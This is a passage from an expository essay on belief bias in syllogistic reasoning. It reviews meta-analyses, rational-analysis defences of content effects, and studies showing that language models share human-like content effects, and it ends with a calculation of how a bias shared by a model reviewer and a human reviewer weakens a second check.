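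### The 2018 meta-analysis

Trippas and colleagues, who included Kellen and Dubé from opposite sides of the debate, published a meta-analysis in 2018. They obtained the individual answers of 993 people who had judged syllogisms and rated their confidence in 22 studies (not the 22 that Klauer and colleagues analysed in 2000). Earlier signal detection analyses had usually pooled everyone's answers, but this one allowed for differences between people, studies and forms of syllogism.

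Pooling people's responses can distort measured discrimination even when every person fits the model perfectly. Trippas and colleagues describe two people who each have a discrimination of 1. The stricter one accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, and the more lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Their average rates are 57% and 28%, which imply a discrimination of only 0.76. So if people's thresholds vary more for one kind of conclusion than for the other, pooling can create an apparent difference in discrimination or hide a real one.

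With these differences taken into account, discrimination was 0.62 for believable conclusions (95% interval 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). The researchers calculated that a difference within 0.01 of zero was about seven times more probable after seeing the data than before. This is good evidence against a large average effect of belief on discrimination, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a small one.

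People in these studies were also poor at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable. A judge with a discrimination of 0.65 and a threshold midway between the curves for valid and invalid arguments would accept 63% of valid arguments and 37% of invalid ones.

The meta-analysis also tested whether the strengths of valid and invalid arguments vary equally, as the formula for discrimination assumes. Dubé's group had found that they didn't, which meant that plain "valid" or "invalid" answers were not enough and researchers would have to repeat much of the past decades' research on belief bias with confidence ratings. Trippas and colleagues found that the two spreads were nearly equal, with a ratio of 1.06 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones. Both 95% intervals included 1.

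They traced the earlier result to pooling. When they deliberately pooled the answers within each study, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21 and its interval no longer included 1. Pooling raises the ratio because combining easy and hard arguments, or good and poor reasoners, gives a wider spread than either group has alone.

They also tested the assumption without confidence ratings. They recruited 125 people online and showed them two, three or four abstract arguments at a time. In one block participants looked for the only valid argument, and in the other they looked for the only invalid one. If the spreads are equal, the two tasks should be equally hard. With two, three and four arguments, participants found the valid one 64%, 43% and 38% of the time, and the invalid one 60%, 43% and 34% of the time. Trippas and colleagues concluded that researchers could safely reanalyse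 older studies with the simpler model if they allowed for differences between people and between arguments. The exception was very easy problems, on which people make too few mistakes.

Winiger and colleagues had 354 people judge eight syllogisms each and fitted a detect-or-guess model to their answers. People could also answer "I don't know", which made it possible to estimate the model without giving different groups different information. The researchers found strong evidence that belief changed how often people guessed "valid", but inconclusive evidence on whether it changed their reasoning.

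### Differences between people

Belief could still affect accuracy in some people even if the average effect is close to zero. In 2013, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that belief affected accuracy as well as the threshold under certain conditions. *The neural correlates of belief bias* lists these conditions as higher cognitive ability, complex syllogisms and unlimited time.

In a 2014 experiment by Trippas and colleagues, 76 psychology undergraduates each judged 64 syllogisms and took a short test of abstract reasoning. Half read the arguments in a pale, ornate font that was hard to read. Among those with the easy font, students with higher test scores had a discrimination of 1.00 for believable conclusions and 1.48 for unbelievable ones, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for students with lower scores. Trippas and colleagues found no such link between ability and the effect of belief on accuracy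 in the group with the difficult font. Reading that font may have used up the attention that abler students would otherwise have given to conclusions they doubted.

The students with higher scores also came closer to holding believable and unbelievable conclusions to the same standard. Across both fonts, their thresholds for the two kinds were about 0.4 apart, compared with about 1.1 for the other students. But when the text was easy to read, they reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions than about believable ones.

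In their 2018 paper, Trippas and colleagues examined the same question using the largest study in their collection, which included 182 people's scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test measures people's inclination to think a problem through, using three problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. Many people say 5 days, but each worker takes 100 days to make a widget, so the answer is 100. The researchers called people "analytic" if they solved at least one problem and "intuitive" if they solved none.

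| | Discrimination, believable | Discrimination, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic (111 people) | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Intuitive (71 people) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

With a threshold midway between the curves, the analytic group would judge 68% of arguments correctly when the conclusion was believable and 75% when it was not. The intuitive group would get about 60% right either way. The analytic group's results fit the mental models theory, which predicts that people search harder for counterexamples when they disbelieve a conclusion. Trippas and colleagues suggest that the intuitive group may find unbelievable statements harder to work with, but a difference of 0.06 is too small to support much of an explanation.

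They also suggest that opposite effects in different people could cancel out and produce the average of nearly zero. But the effects wouldn't have cancelled in this sample, where weighting the two groups by size gives an average difference of about 0.26 in favour of unbelievable conclusions, compared with 0.05 across the 22 studies. These two groups would average 0.05 only if about a fifth of people were analytic, and 61% of this sample were. Many of the other studies must therefore have found less benefit from disbelief, perhaps because some imposed a ten-second limit or used a difficult font. The view that belief affects only the threshold fits people who reason poorly or in a hurry better than it fits able people who have time to think.

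### Back to the 1983 rates

The formula gives the following values for discrimination when applied to the acceptance rates from 1983.

| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

A moving threshold therefore can't explain these rates by itself, at least taken at face value. In Experiment 1, students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often when the conclusion was believable. A threshold produces that result only if the judge can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones at all, or accepts or rejects everything.

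The estimate of zero discrimination depends on very few people, however, because there were only 24 students. If one more student had accepted the valid argument with the believable conclusion and two fewer had accepted the invalid one, discrimination would have been nearly 0.8. Acceptance rates close to 100% are a poor basis for measuring discrimination because small changes in the rate produce large changes in z.

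The larger experiments are harder to dismiss, although their rates are also pooled. Variation in people's thresholds could have lowered measured discrimination for believable conclusions. If everyone has the same discrimination and their thresholds follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, pooling divides discrimination by √(1 + s²). To explain the whole difference this way, s would have to be about 1.9 in Experiment 2 and 1.5 in Experiment 3 for believable conclusions, and zero for unbelievable ones. That is a lot of variation, given that the two thresholds in the worked example are only 1 apart. Pooling may have exaggerated the difference in 1983, but it probably didn't create all of it.

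The 1983 students may have resembled the analytic group, whose values of 0.91 and 1.38 are close to those from the two larger experiments. They may also have tried harder. Each student in Experiment 1 judged four arguments, whereas people in the signal detection studies usually judged between 32 and 64, and Winiger and Trippas's team both suspect that long sessions reduce effort. But Winiger's participants judged only eight arguments each and still showed no clear effect. The 1983 results are best read as evidence that belief can affect discrimination in some people and conditions, but not that it usually does.

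### Stricter standards and better checking

The judge in the worked example accepts 69% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Applying the stricter threshold to all arguments with believable conclusions would reduce that to 31%, but the judge would then reject 31% of the valid ones instead of 7%. To accept 93% of valid arguments and only 31% of invalid ones, the judge would need a discrimination of 2. Changing the threshold can't achieve that, because the judge would have to get better at finding flaws.

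People's threshold for accepting an argument may be easier to change than their ability to find flaws. Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015) note that rewards and the share of cases that call for a particular answer can shift people's responses in tasks ranging from memory to lie detection. A reviewer might therefore become stricter after hearing that most submissions contain an error, or if wrongly accepting an argument were penalized more heavily than wrongly rejecting one. But Trippas and colleagues warn that when experimenters try to shift people's thresholds, they tend to move only a little. The emphatic instructions in the third 1983 experiment also did not remove the bias.

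Judging all arguments more strictly would also leave the bias in place. If the judge raised both thresholds by 1, they would accept fewer invalid arguments of both kinds, but the gap between the thresholds would not change and the content-effect score would still be 0.31. To reduce the bias, instructions or incentives would have to raise the threshold for believable conclusions more than the threshold for unbelievable ones.

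## The view that relying on prior knowledge is reasonable

Using a lower threshold for accepting arguments with believable conclusions is a mistake only if believability is unrelated to validity. The two are unrelated in the usual experiments, because researchers give believable conclusions to as many invalid arguments as valid ones. The judge in the worked example accepts 93% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 69% of invalid ones. If 73% of the arguments with believable conclusions were valid, the judge would be right about 76% of them, compared with 69% using the higher threshold that the judge applies to unbelievable conclusions. If only half were valid, the judge would be right about 62% with the lower threshold and 69% with the higher one.

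Some psychologists argue that content effects are sensible habits that people bring to an unusual task. Outside the laboratory, people mostly want true conclusions, and they use what they know to reach them. Chater and Oaksford (1999) give an example in *The Probability Heuristics Model of Syllogistic Reasoning*. People who are told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety can fly, but they give up that conclusion if they learn that Tweety is an ostrich. In standard logic, a new premise can never overturn a valid conclusion. Chater and Oaksford argue that probability theory is a better standard for everyday reasoning because it allows for conclusions that are likely but not certain.

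A surprising conclusion is evidence of a mistake in the argument. If the conclusion is false, either a premise is false or the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Someone deciding what to believe has good reason to be suspicious in both cases, but the argument is invalid only if the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Choosing the most informative card

The most detailed defence of this kind concerns the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of the cards A, K, 4 and 7 to turn over to test the rule that a vowel has an even number on the back. The standard answer is A and 7, on the assumption that people should look only for cards that could refute the rule. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, assume instead that people choose the cards they expect to be most informative about whether the rule holds.

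Their everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people feel sick. An investigator could ask someone who has eaten tripe, someone who hasn't, someone who feels sick or someone who feels well. The investigator compares two possibilities: everyone who eats tripe feels sick, or tripe and sickness are unrelated. If the first has probability P, the investigator's uncertainty, measured in bits, is:

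> uncertainty = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

The uncertainty is 1 bit when the two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the investigator is sure. Each possible answer would change P and therefore the uncertainty. The *expected information gain* from asking someone is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is.

The table applies this calculation to two imaginary populations, starting from even odds. In one, 10% of people have eaten tripe, and 10% of those who haven't eaten it feel sick. In the other, both figures are 50%.

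| Person to ask | Matching card | Gain when both are rare | Gain when both are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Feels sick | 4 | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Has not eaten tripe | K | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When tripe-eating is rare, a person who feels well has probably not eaten any, so asking them usually reveals little. Asking a sick person is more useful, because the chance that they have eaten tripe is 53% if tripe always causes sickness and 10% if the two are unrelated. Ranking the options by how much they are expected to reveal then gives the same order as people's choices in the card puzzle, where they pick A most often, then 4, 7 and K. Oaksford and Chater argue that most things people name and make rules about are rare, so choosing the 4 is a good strategy in everyday life.

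Even numbers are not rare, however, since they make up half of all numbers. With that proportion and five vowels among 26 letters, the same calculation gives 0.10 bits for the 7 and only 0.02 for the 4. Oaksford and Chater reply that people may reasonably carry over what they have learned from other rules, in which case choosing the 4 would be a good habit that works badly for these cards.

For realistic rules such as the drinking age, they also consider the costs and benefits of checking. They draw on a 1994 experiment by Kris Kirby, in which participants decided whether to check people of different ages in a bar. The table shows the share of participants who chose to check each young person.

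| Instructions | 19-year-old | 12-year-old | 4-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of being fired | 86% | 76% | 71% |
| Could be fired for checking an innocent customer | 81% | 47% | 39% |
| Could be fired for missing a guilty one | 97% | 86% | 80% |

All three need checking under the logic of the rule, regardless of the instructions. Participants checked less often when a violation was unlikely or a false accusation would have serious consequences, as a sensible bar employee might. Oaksford and Chater's predictions correlated at 0.94 with Kirby's results, but they chose the values for the probabilities and consequences themselves, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

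Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that Oaksford and Chater's analysis used the wrong standard of rationality and could not account for some of the data, and D. Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater answered both critiques in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), where they modified the model to deal with the data. In *Oaksford & Chater's theory of reasoning*, Oberauer (2009) objected that their model treats "if p then q" as a claim that q depends on p, although elsewhere they hold that it means q is very likely given p.

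Direct tests have given mixed support. *Probabilistic Effects in Data Selection* (Oaksford, Chater and Grainger, 1999) varied how common the things mentioned in the rules were. In the first experiment, this affected which cards the 128 participants chose, but only partly as predicted.

### Probable conclusions in syllogisms

The selection task has no conclusion to believe, so this defence doesn't automatically cover belief bias. Chater and Oaksford extended the approach to syllogisms by proposing that people use shortcuts based on how informative each premise is. A statement is informative if learning that it is true would be surprising. "All A are B" is very informative, because it is false of most pairs of categories. "Some A are B" is less informative, and "no A are B" is less informative still, because most categories don't overlap. "Some A are not B" is almost always true, so it gives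 very little information.

The main shortcut is to give the conclusion the same form as the less informative premise. If all beekeepers are artists and some chemists are beekeepers, the less informative premise begins with "some", so the shortcut gives the conclusion that some chemists are artists, which is correct. Chater and Oaksford show that the shortcut nearly always gives the most informative valid conclusion when there is one. But it also gives a conclusion when nothing follows, and they assume that most people are poor at testing the result.

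The shortcut could explain why people accept the argument that all roses have petals and all flowers have petals, so all roses are flowers. Both premises begin with "all", so the shortcut gives a conclusion that does too. But it gives the same form of conclusion from the premises that all dogs have lungs and all cats have lungs, and hardly anyone accepts that all cats are dogs. The shortcut depends on words such as "all" and "some" and on the position of the terms, not on what the terms mean, so it can't produce belief bias by itself.

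Chater and Oaksford explain belief bias separately from their model of syllogistic reasoning. They suggest that people may be unable to switch off their everyday habit of using background knowledge, and they acknowledge that this explanation is compatible with rival theories. Their model's good fit to other syllogism data is therefore not evidence that belief bias is reasonable. "Unable" may also be too strong, because in the 2014 experiment by Trippas, Handley and Verde, students with higher reasoning scores came much closer to using the same threshold for believable and unbelievable conclusions.

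### Shortcuts that save effort

A *resource-rational* account describes what a reasoner should do with limited time, memory and computing power. In *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, Dasgupta (2019) argues that people save effort by reusing earlier inferences instead of working out each answer from scratch. Reuse works well on familiar kinds of question but causes errors on unusual ones.

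Dasgupta tested the idea on a standard problem in which people see balls drawn from an urn and judge whether the urn holds mostly red or mostly blue balls. People usually respond too weakly to the evidence. She trained a small neural network on problems from 15 such experiments. The network made the same kind of error as people when its middle layer had only two units, but its answers were almost exactly right when the layer had eight. She then retrained the two-unit network on problems of which 90% had nearly equal numbers of red and blue balls, so that the evidence was usually uninformative. Afterwards, the network responded even more weakly to strong evidence.

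In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) include belief bias among the effects their theory explains. For syllogisms, the explanation would be that people have learned from experience that good arguments usually have believable conclusions, and they rely on this even when an experimenter has removed the connection. However, the theory was built for judgments of probability, so its support for this account is indirect. If content effects come from learning, they need not be limited to people. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ask whether simple learning from natural data could produce them.

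### What a true conclusion tells a reviewer

How much a reviewer can learn from a conclusion depends on how often bad arguments reach true ones. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 70 of every 100 arguments are good, meaning sound, so their conclusions are always true. Let r be the share of bad arguments that also reach true conclusions. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

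> chance that an argument with a true conclusion is good = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × r)

| | r = 20% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments with true conclusions | 70 | 70 |
| Bad arguments with true conclusions | 6 | 27 |
| Chance that an argument with a true conclusion is good | 70/76 = 92% | 70/97 = 72% |

If r is 20%, a true conclusion raises the chance that the argument is good from 70% to 92%, even before anyone reads the argument. If r is 90%, the chance rises only to 72%.

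The lower value of r applies to authors who make honest mistakes and have no idea what the answer should be. Their errors lead to many different conclusions, most of which look wrong. The higher value applies to authors who are skilled at reaching acceptable conclusions by any route, such as a student who knows the answer from the back of the book and adjusts the working until it gives that answer. These authors have already discarded the arguments whose conclusions look wrong, so a reviewer who applies the same test will catch few of the bad arguments that remain.

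Reviewers are also sometimes wrong about what is true. Suppose a reviewer judges 90% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones correctly, whether the argument is good or bad. If the reviewer believes the conclusion, the chance that the argument is good is 89% with r at 20% and 72% with r at 90%, much as before. If the reviewer disbelieves it, the chances are 24% and 56%. So when authors are skilled at reaching acceptable conclusions, a reviewer who rejects every argument whose conclusion they disbelieve will mostly be rejecting good arguments.

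Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people revised their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was. *Knowledge through social networks* describes this as a strategy for judging sources people have never met, such as climate scientists. The strategy makes sense when there is little else to go on, but a reviewer can examine the argument itself, and looking at the conclusion is a poor substitute for that.

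### The circularity objection

One objection to this defence is that experimenters told participants to judge only validity, so their beliefs about the conclusion were irrelevant. Habits that work well in everyday life might explain participants' wrong answers without making those answers correct. Oaksford and Chater accept a version of this distinction. They claim that people's choices in the selection task are well adapted to the world, but leave open whether people reason by the correct rules.

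A reviewer who accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable can't then treat the argument as a new reason to believe that conclusion. Doing so would be circular, because it would count the reviewer's original belief twice.

One reply is that belief in a claim and trust in its source can properly support each other, as long as each piece of evidence is counted only once. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and that its author is equally likely to be always right or guessing at random. When the author asserts the claim, Bayes' theorem raises its probability to 92% and the chance that the author is reliable from 50% to 62%. The reader can use that extra trust when the author makes a different claim. But if the reader repeats the calculation for the original claim with the new figures, its probability rises to 98% without any new evidence.

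This reply defends a careful reader who keeps track of where their confidence came from, but not a reviewer whose approval is supposed to be a check on the argument. A reviewer who passes every argument with a believable conclusion will pass bad arguments as readily as good ones. The editor then learns only what the reviewer thinks of the conclusion, not whether the argument supports it.

Whether missing a flaw in an argument matters depends on what the argument is for. If someone adds up a restaurant bill and gets the total that everyone expected, the diners can pay it without checking each step. They only need the right total, and their own estimates are independent evidence for it. The same is true of many practical questions when people already have good grounds for an answer and will not use the reasoning again.

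The reasoning itself must hold when it is the main reason to believe the conclusion, as in a proof of a new theorem, or when a decision is legitimate only if the evidence supports the decision. Trippas and colleagues say that relying on prior belief is useful in many settings but can do harm in a court of law. A juror who already thinks the defendant is guilty still has to ask whether the prosecution's evidence shows it.

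People also need sound reasoning when they will reuse a method. A student can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, and the answer is correct. Crossing out the two threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A teacher who checks only the first answer will mark it right, and the student will keep using the method.

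## Whether people and language models fail on the same arguments

If people rely on believability because it is usually a good guide, a language model trained on human writing might learn to do the same. Lampinen and colleagues tested this on models that newer ones have since replaced. The first version of their study, in 2022, covered only models. They gave the same problems to people in 2023 and published the comparison in 2024.

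People and language models can both show belief bias without failing on the same arguments. Two judges could each accept half of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, yet accept none of the same ones. The second judge would then catch all of the first judge's mistakes, but would catch none if both had accepted the same half.

### Three tasks with new problems

Well-known reasoning problems are easy to find online, so a model's training data may include them and their answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore wrote new problems for three tasks.

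The easiest task was to complete a comparison. Given "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are", the judge chose between "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". In the version that conflicted with belief, the premise was that seas are smaller than puddles, so the correct answer was "bigger than seas".

The second task used 12 sets of four syllogisms, which crossed validity with believability as the 1983 experiments did. One invalid argument with a believable conclusion was that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent things, so some diamonds are transparent things. None of the new syllogisms used statements of the form "some A are not B", which was the form of every conclusion in 1983.

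The third task was the Wason selection task, with 12 realistic rules and 12 arbitrary ones. One realistic rule was that clients who are going skydiving must have a parachute. One arbitrary rule was that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Each answer had to be exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. All three tasks also had versions with invented words such as "vuffs" and "feps".

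The researchers tested five models. Chinchilla, PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L were trained only to predict text, while Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct were also trained to follow instructions. None of them wrote out any reasoning. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. For the syllogisms and the cards, they corrected for how likely each answer was without the question.

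The 985 human participants were recruited online in the UK. Each did one problem from each task and then rated how believable some statements from other problems were. The ratings confirmed that people found the "believable" statements much more believable than the others.

### Similar effects on average

On the comparisons, people and models were nearly always right, and content had no reliable effect on accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when belief agreed with logic. For three of the models, the paper's statistical results are enough to calculate accuracy on each kind of item.

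| | Belief agrees with logic | Belief conflicts with logic | Content-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 0.31 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 0.58 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 0.42 |

PaLM 2-M scored below chance on the conflict items. Its score and Flan-PaLM 2's are within the 0.39 to 0.65 range from the 1983 experiments, and Chinchilla's is below it.

People and models also made the same mistake most often, which was calling an invalid argument valid when its conclusion was believable. Giving Chinchilla five solved examples reduced the bias only slightly. The model was much less biased when it had to pick the correct conclusion from a list. Lampinen and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that people are less biased when they choose between a valid argument and an invalid one.

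People did no better than chance overall on the selection task, even when a second group of 360 could earn a bonus for a correct answer. People who took longer did better. The regressions imply that the slowest 15% solved about 38% of the problems with realistic rules and 16% of those with arbitrary ones, compared with about 12% and 8% for everyone else. The models were generally more accurate than people, and their accuracy depended more on whether the rule was realistic. The advantage for realistic rules was statistically reliable in three models and borderline in the other two.

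### Accuracy on individual problems

Lampinen and colleagues compared people's and models' accuracy on each problem to find out whether both had trouble with the same ones. They controlled for whether the conclusion was believable and, for syllogisms, whether belief agreed with logic. Any remaining link between people's and models' accuracy would mean that they shared more than a general preference for believable conclusions.

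On two of the three tasks, the models were generally more accurate on the problems that people got right more often. If people were 10 percentage points more accurate on one syllogism than on another of the same type, the models were about 5 points more accurate on it. For the comparisons, the same human difference corresponded to about 2.5 points for the models. There was no reliable link on the selection task, which people rarely got right.

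The link between human and model performance on syllogisms could come from their logical form, since some forms are harder than others, or from their subject matter. Its size is also uncertain. Only about ten people judged each syllogism, so the human accuracies are rough, which would tend to make a real link look weaker. The analysis also overstates how certain the link is, because it treated the five models' results on each syllogism as independent evidence, although the models may have had trouble with it for the same reason.

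The researchers also compared people's response times with the models' confidence, measured by how much more probable a model's chosen answer was than its second choice. Models were less confident on comparisons and syllogisms that people answered slowly, even after allowing for content and for whether the answers were correct. The link was barely statistically significant for syllogisms and did not appear in the selection task. People may answer slowly because the logic is difficult or because the sentences take longer to read, so the link is weaker evidence of shared errors than the accuracy results.

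### Where people and models differed

On the selection task, people and models tended to make different mistakes. People usually picked the two cards that the rule mentions, such as the A and the 4 in the original puzzle. They also often picked both letters or both numbers. The models made these mistakes less often, but they more often picked a card like the K, which cannot break the rule, together with one of the numbers.

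Part of this difference may come from how the researchers determined the models' answers. When they used the raw probabilities without the correction, some models' errors looked more like people's, and PaLM 2-L solved more than 75% of the problems in every condition, including the arbitrary rules. All the models that performed above chance still did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones.

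Two of the models also lacked the interaction that made the 1983 results famous and that the accounts based on checking are meant to explain. In people, PaLM 2-L, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, validity affected the answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M, it had about the same effect either way. These two models still had a strong belief bias, mostly accepting believable conclusions and rejecting unbelievable ones whether or not the argument was valid.

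On syllogisms with invented words such as "vuffs", people leaned slightly towards answering "valid" but still took some account of the logic. The PaLM models were also fairly sensitive to the logic, but Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 tended to answer "valid" whatever the argument. With invented words on the selection task, people did no better than chance, while the PaLM 2 models sometimes did as well as they did with realistic rules.

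The researchers also made odd rules by combining halves of realistic ones, such as a rule that doctors must have a parachute. People did poorly on these, but the models did well above chance, and the PaLM 2 models did better on them than on the realistic rules. The models did poorly too when a rule contradicted expectations, such as one requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit.

### Mistakes that have nothing to do with belief

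People and models might also share mistakes that come from an argument's form. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, using unrelated terms, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that belief would favour no conclusion. They asked four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 what followed from each of the 64 possible pairs of premises, and compared the answers with those of 139 people from an earlier experiment.

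A conclusion follows from 27 of the 64 pairs of premises. On these, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The pairs that PaLM 2 found hard were also hard for people, but the larger models solved some that people usually got wrong. For example, if some bakers are artists and no bakers are chemists, then some artists are not chemists. People did barely better than chance on problems of this form.

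People and language models also gave some of the same wrong answers. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% correctly conclude that some chemists are not artists. The three problems on which people most consistently gave the same wrong answer also stood out in the PaLM 2 results. The larger PaLM 2 models were somewhat more prone to such errors.

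The overlap depended on the model. Meta's Llama 2 was about as accurate as people overall but failed on some problems that people find easy, such as "some A are B, all B are C". The PaLM 2 models almost never answered that nothing follows, although this was correct for 37 of the 64 pairs. People are also reluctant to give that answer, but much less so. Eisape and colleagues found that the models could give it when asked in a different way, so at least part of the problem came from how the question was posed.

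### Other kinds of argument

Other researchers, using different sets of syllogisms, have also found belief bias in models. Leonardo Bertolazzi, Albert Gatt and Raffaella Bernardi reported in 2024 that models choosing a conclusion from a list preferred believable ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. Two studies from 2023 and 2024, which used a collection of syllogisms called NeuBAROCO, found that models tended to make mistakes when a conclusion contradicted common sense, according to *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025).

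Two studies from 2025 went beyond ordinary syllogisms. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on six sets of problems. One was their own, with 1,800 problems in propositional logic, which deals with how words such as "if", "or" and "not" combine statements. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On average, they were right 72% of the time when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't.

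The gap depended on the rule of logic. It was very small for modus ponens (if p then q; p; so q), which people also find easy. It was about 32 points for the rule that concludes q from "p or q" and "not p", and above 30 points for another rule involving negation. Adding steps to an argument did not widen the gap. Joishy and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge interferes from the start, and that the models do not simply lose track of long arguments.

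But Joishy and colleagues plot these gaps only for valid arguments. A model that accepts believable conclusions more readily would do better on valid arguments that have them, even if it judged validity equally well whether or not the conclusion was believable. The gap also doesn't show how often models accept invalid arguments.

Ozeki and colleagues tested five models, without written reasoning, on arguments about what is obligatory or permitted, such as inferring that something is permitted because it is obligatory. On these one-step inferences, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the content agreed with common sense, 87% when it was nonsense and 72% when it contradicted common sense. Three other models also did better when the content agreed with common sense.

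The paper reports the fifth model, Phi-4, as an exception that scored 76% on problems whose content agreed with common sense and 88% on problems whose content contradicted it. These figures are probably swapped. The other models' percentages fit 200 problems that agreed with common sense and 220 that contradicted it, and 88% of 220 is not a whole number. Swapping them makes Phi-4's results add up exactly to its overall score of 82.5%. All five models would then show the same effect on this task. On syllogisms about obligations, three models did better when the content agreed with common sense, one did equally well on both kinds and one did worse.

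Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong on these problems may be reasonable. GPT-4o often rejected the inference from an obligation to a permission, and one problem worded the permission as "you can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o answered that this doesn't follow from an obligation to do so, because an obligation leaves no choice. The answer key counts that as wrong, but many people would probably agree with the model.

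Ozeki and colleagues also compared these problems with matching ones about what is certain or possible. Psychologists commonly assume that people find reasoning about obligations easier. GPT-4o fitted that pattern on syllogisms, scoring 78% on obligations and 63% on certainty, but on one-step inferences it scored 84% on obligations and 94% on certainty. Because Ozeki and colleagues relied on published findings about people, their results are better evidence of how widespread content effects are in models than of whether people would fail on the same problems.

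### Where a shared bias could come from

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the similarity between people and models. One is that models copy human mistakes. Their training text includes bad arguments that people accepted because they liked the conclusion, and models that learn to predict this text also learn to reproduce the errors. People might also acquire the bias partly by learning from each other.

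The other explanation is that people and models both learn to rely on believability because most of what people encounter, and most of the text models are trained on, is believable. Relying on what is usually true helps people draw correct conclusions in familiar situations, and it helps models predict text. More specifically, Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. Because the training text rarely includes valid arguments with false premises, a model may never learn to distinguish validity from truth.

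Their measurements show that the models confuse validity with truth. They compared the change in a model's internal activity between answering "invalid" and "valid" with the change between answering "false" and "true". The two changes were similar, and the more similar they were in a model, the larger its content effects tended to be. Adding the false-to-true change to a model's activity while it judged an argument could also flip its answer from "invalid" to "valid". This explains how the bias works inside a model, but either kind of training could have produced it.

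Existing comparisons don't settle whether language models make the same errors as people because they copy human answers. PaLM 2 gave the same wrong answers as people to problems about artists, bakers and chemists, where prior beliefs couldn't help, either because it copied them or because those problems may be hard for any reasoner that takes shortcuts. PaLM 2 also solved problems that most people get wrong, which simple copying would not explain. Eisape and colleagues found only partial support for copying and suggest that the computer code in PaLM 2's training data may have taught it to reason better.

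A clearer test would be to train models on text in which researchers control the arguments, as Lampinen and colleagues propose in general terms. Suppose a model were trained only on correct reasoning, but nearly all the valid arguments had true conclusions. The bias should disappear if it comes from copying mistakes, because the text would contain none, but it should remain if it comes from the link between validity and truth in that text.

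The text could also describe an invented world, with facts that no person has ever believed. If a model then favoured invalid arguments for those facts, it could not have copied the habit from people. In 2024, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi tried training a model on arguments about nonsense words as a remedy. That training would not separate the two explanations, because it removes both human mistakes and the link with truth.

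The cause of belief bias in language models matters to anyone choosing a reviewer. If models copy human mistakes, developers could reduce the bias by removing bad arguments from the training text. If the bias comes from learning what is usually true, removing those arguments would not be enough. Models from different developers would then probably share the bias, because they learn about the same world.

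### What sharing does to a second check

A simple calculation shows how much a shared bias could weaken a second check. Suppose a model and then a person review 100 invalid arguments, half of which have believable conclusions. The model is Qwen2.5-32B answering without written reasoning, as tested by Bertolazzi and colleagues. It accepts as valid 32.5% of the arguments with believable conclusions and 2% of the others. The person accepts 92% and 8%, like the students in Experiment 1 from 1983.

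The model passes about 16 of the 50 invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 1 of the other 50. Nearly all of these 17 mistakes have believable conclusions, and the person passes 92% of invalid arguments of that kind, so about 15 get past both reviewers. If believability made no difference to the person, who passes half of all the invalid arguments on average, only about 9 would get through.

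The general formula is:

> share that both pass = (model's average pass rate × person's average pass rate) + covariance

The *covariance* measures whether the person is more likely to pass the arguments that the model is more likely to pass. The product of the averages is 0.1725 × 0.50 = 0.086, and adding the covariance of 0.064 gives 0.150, or 15 in 100. The formula assumes that neither reviewer's verdict on an argument influences the other's.

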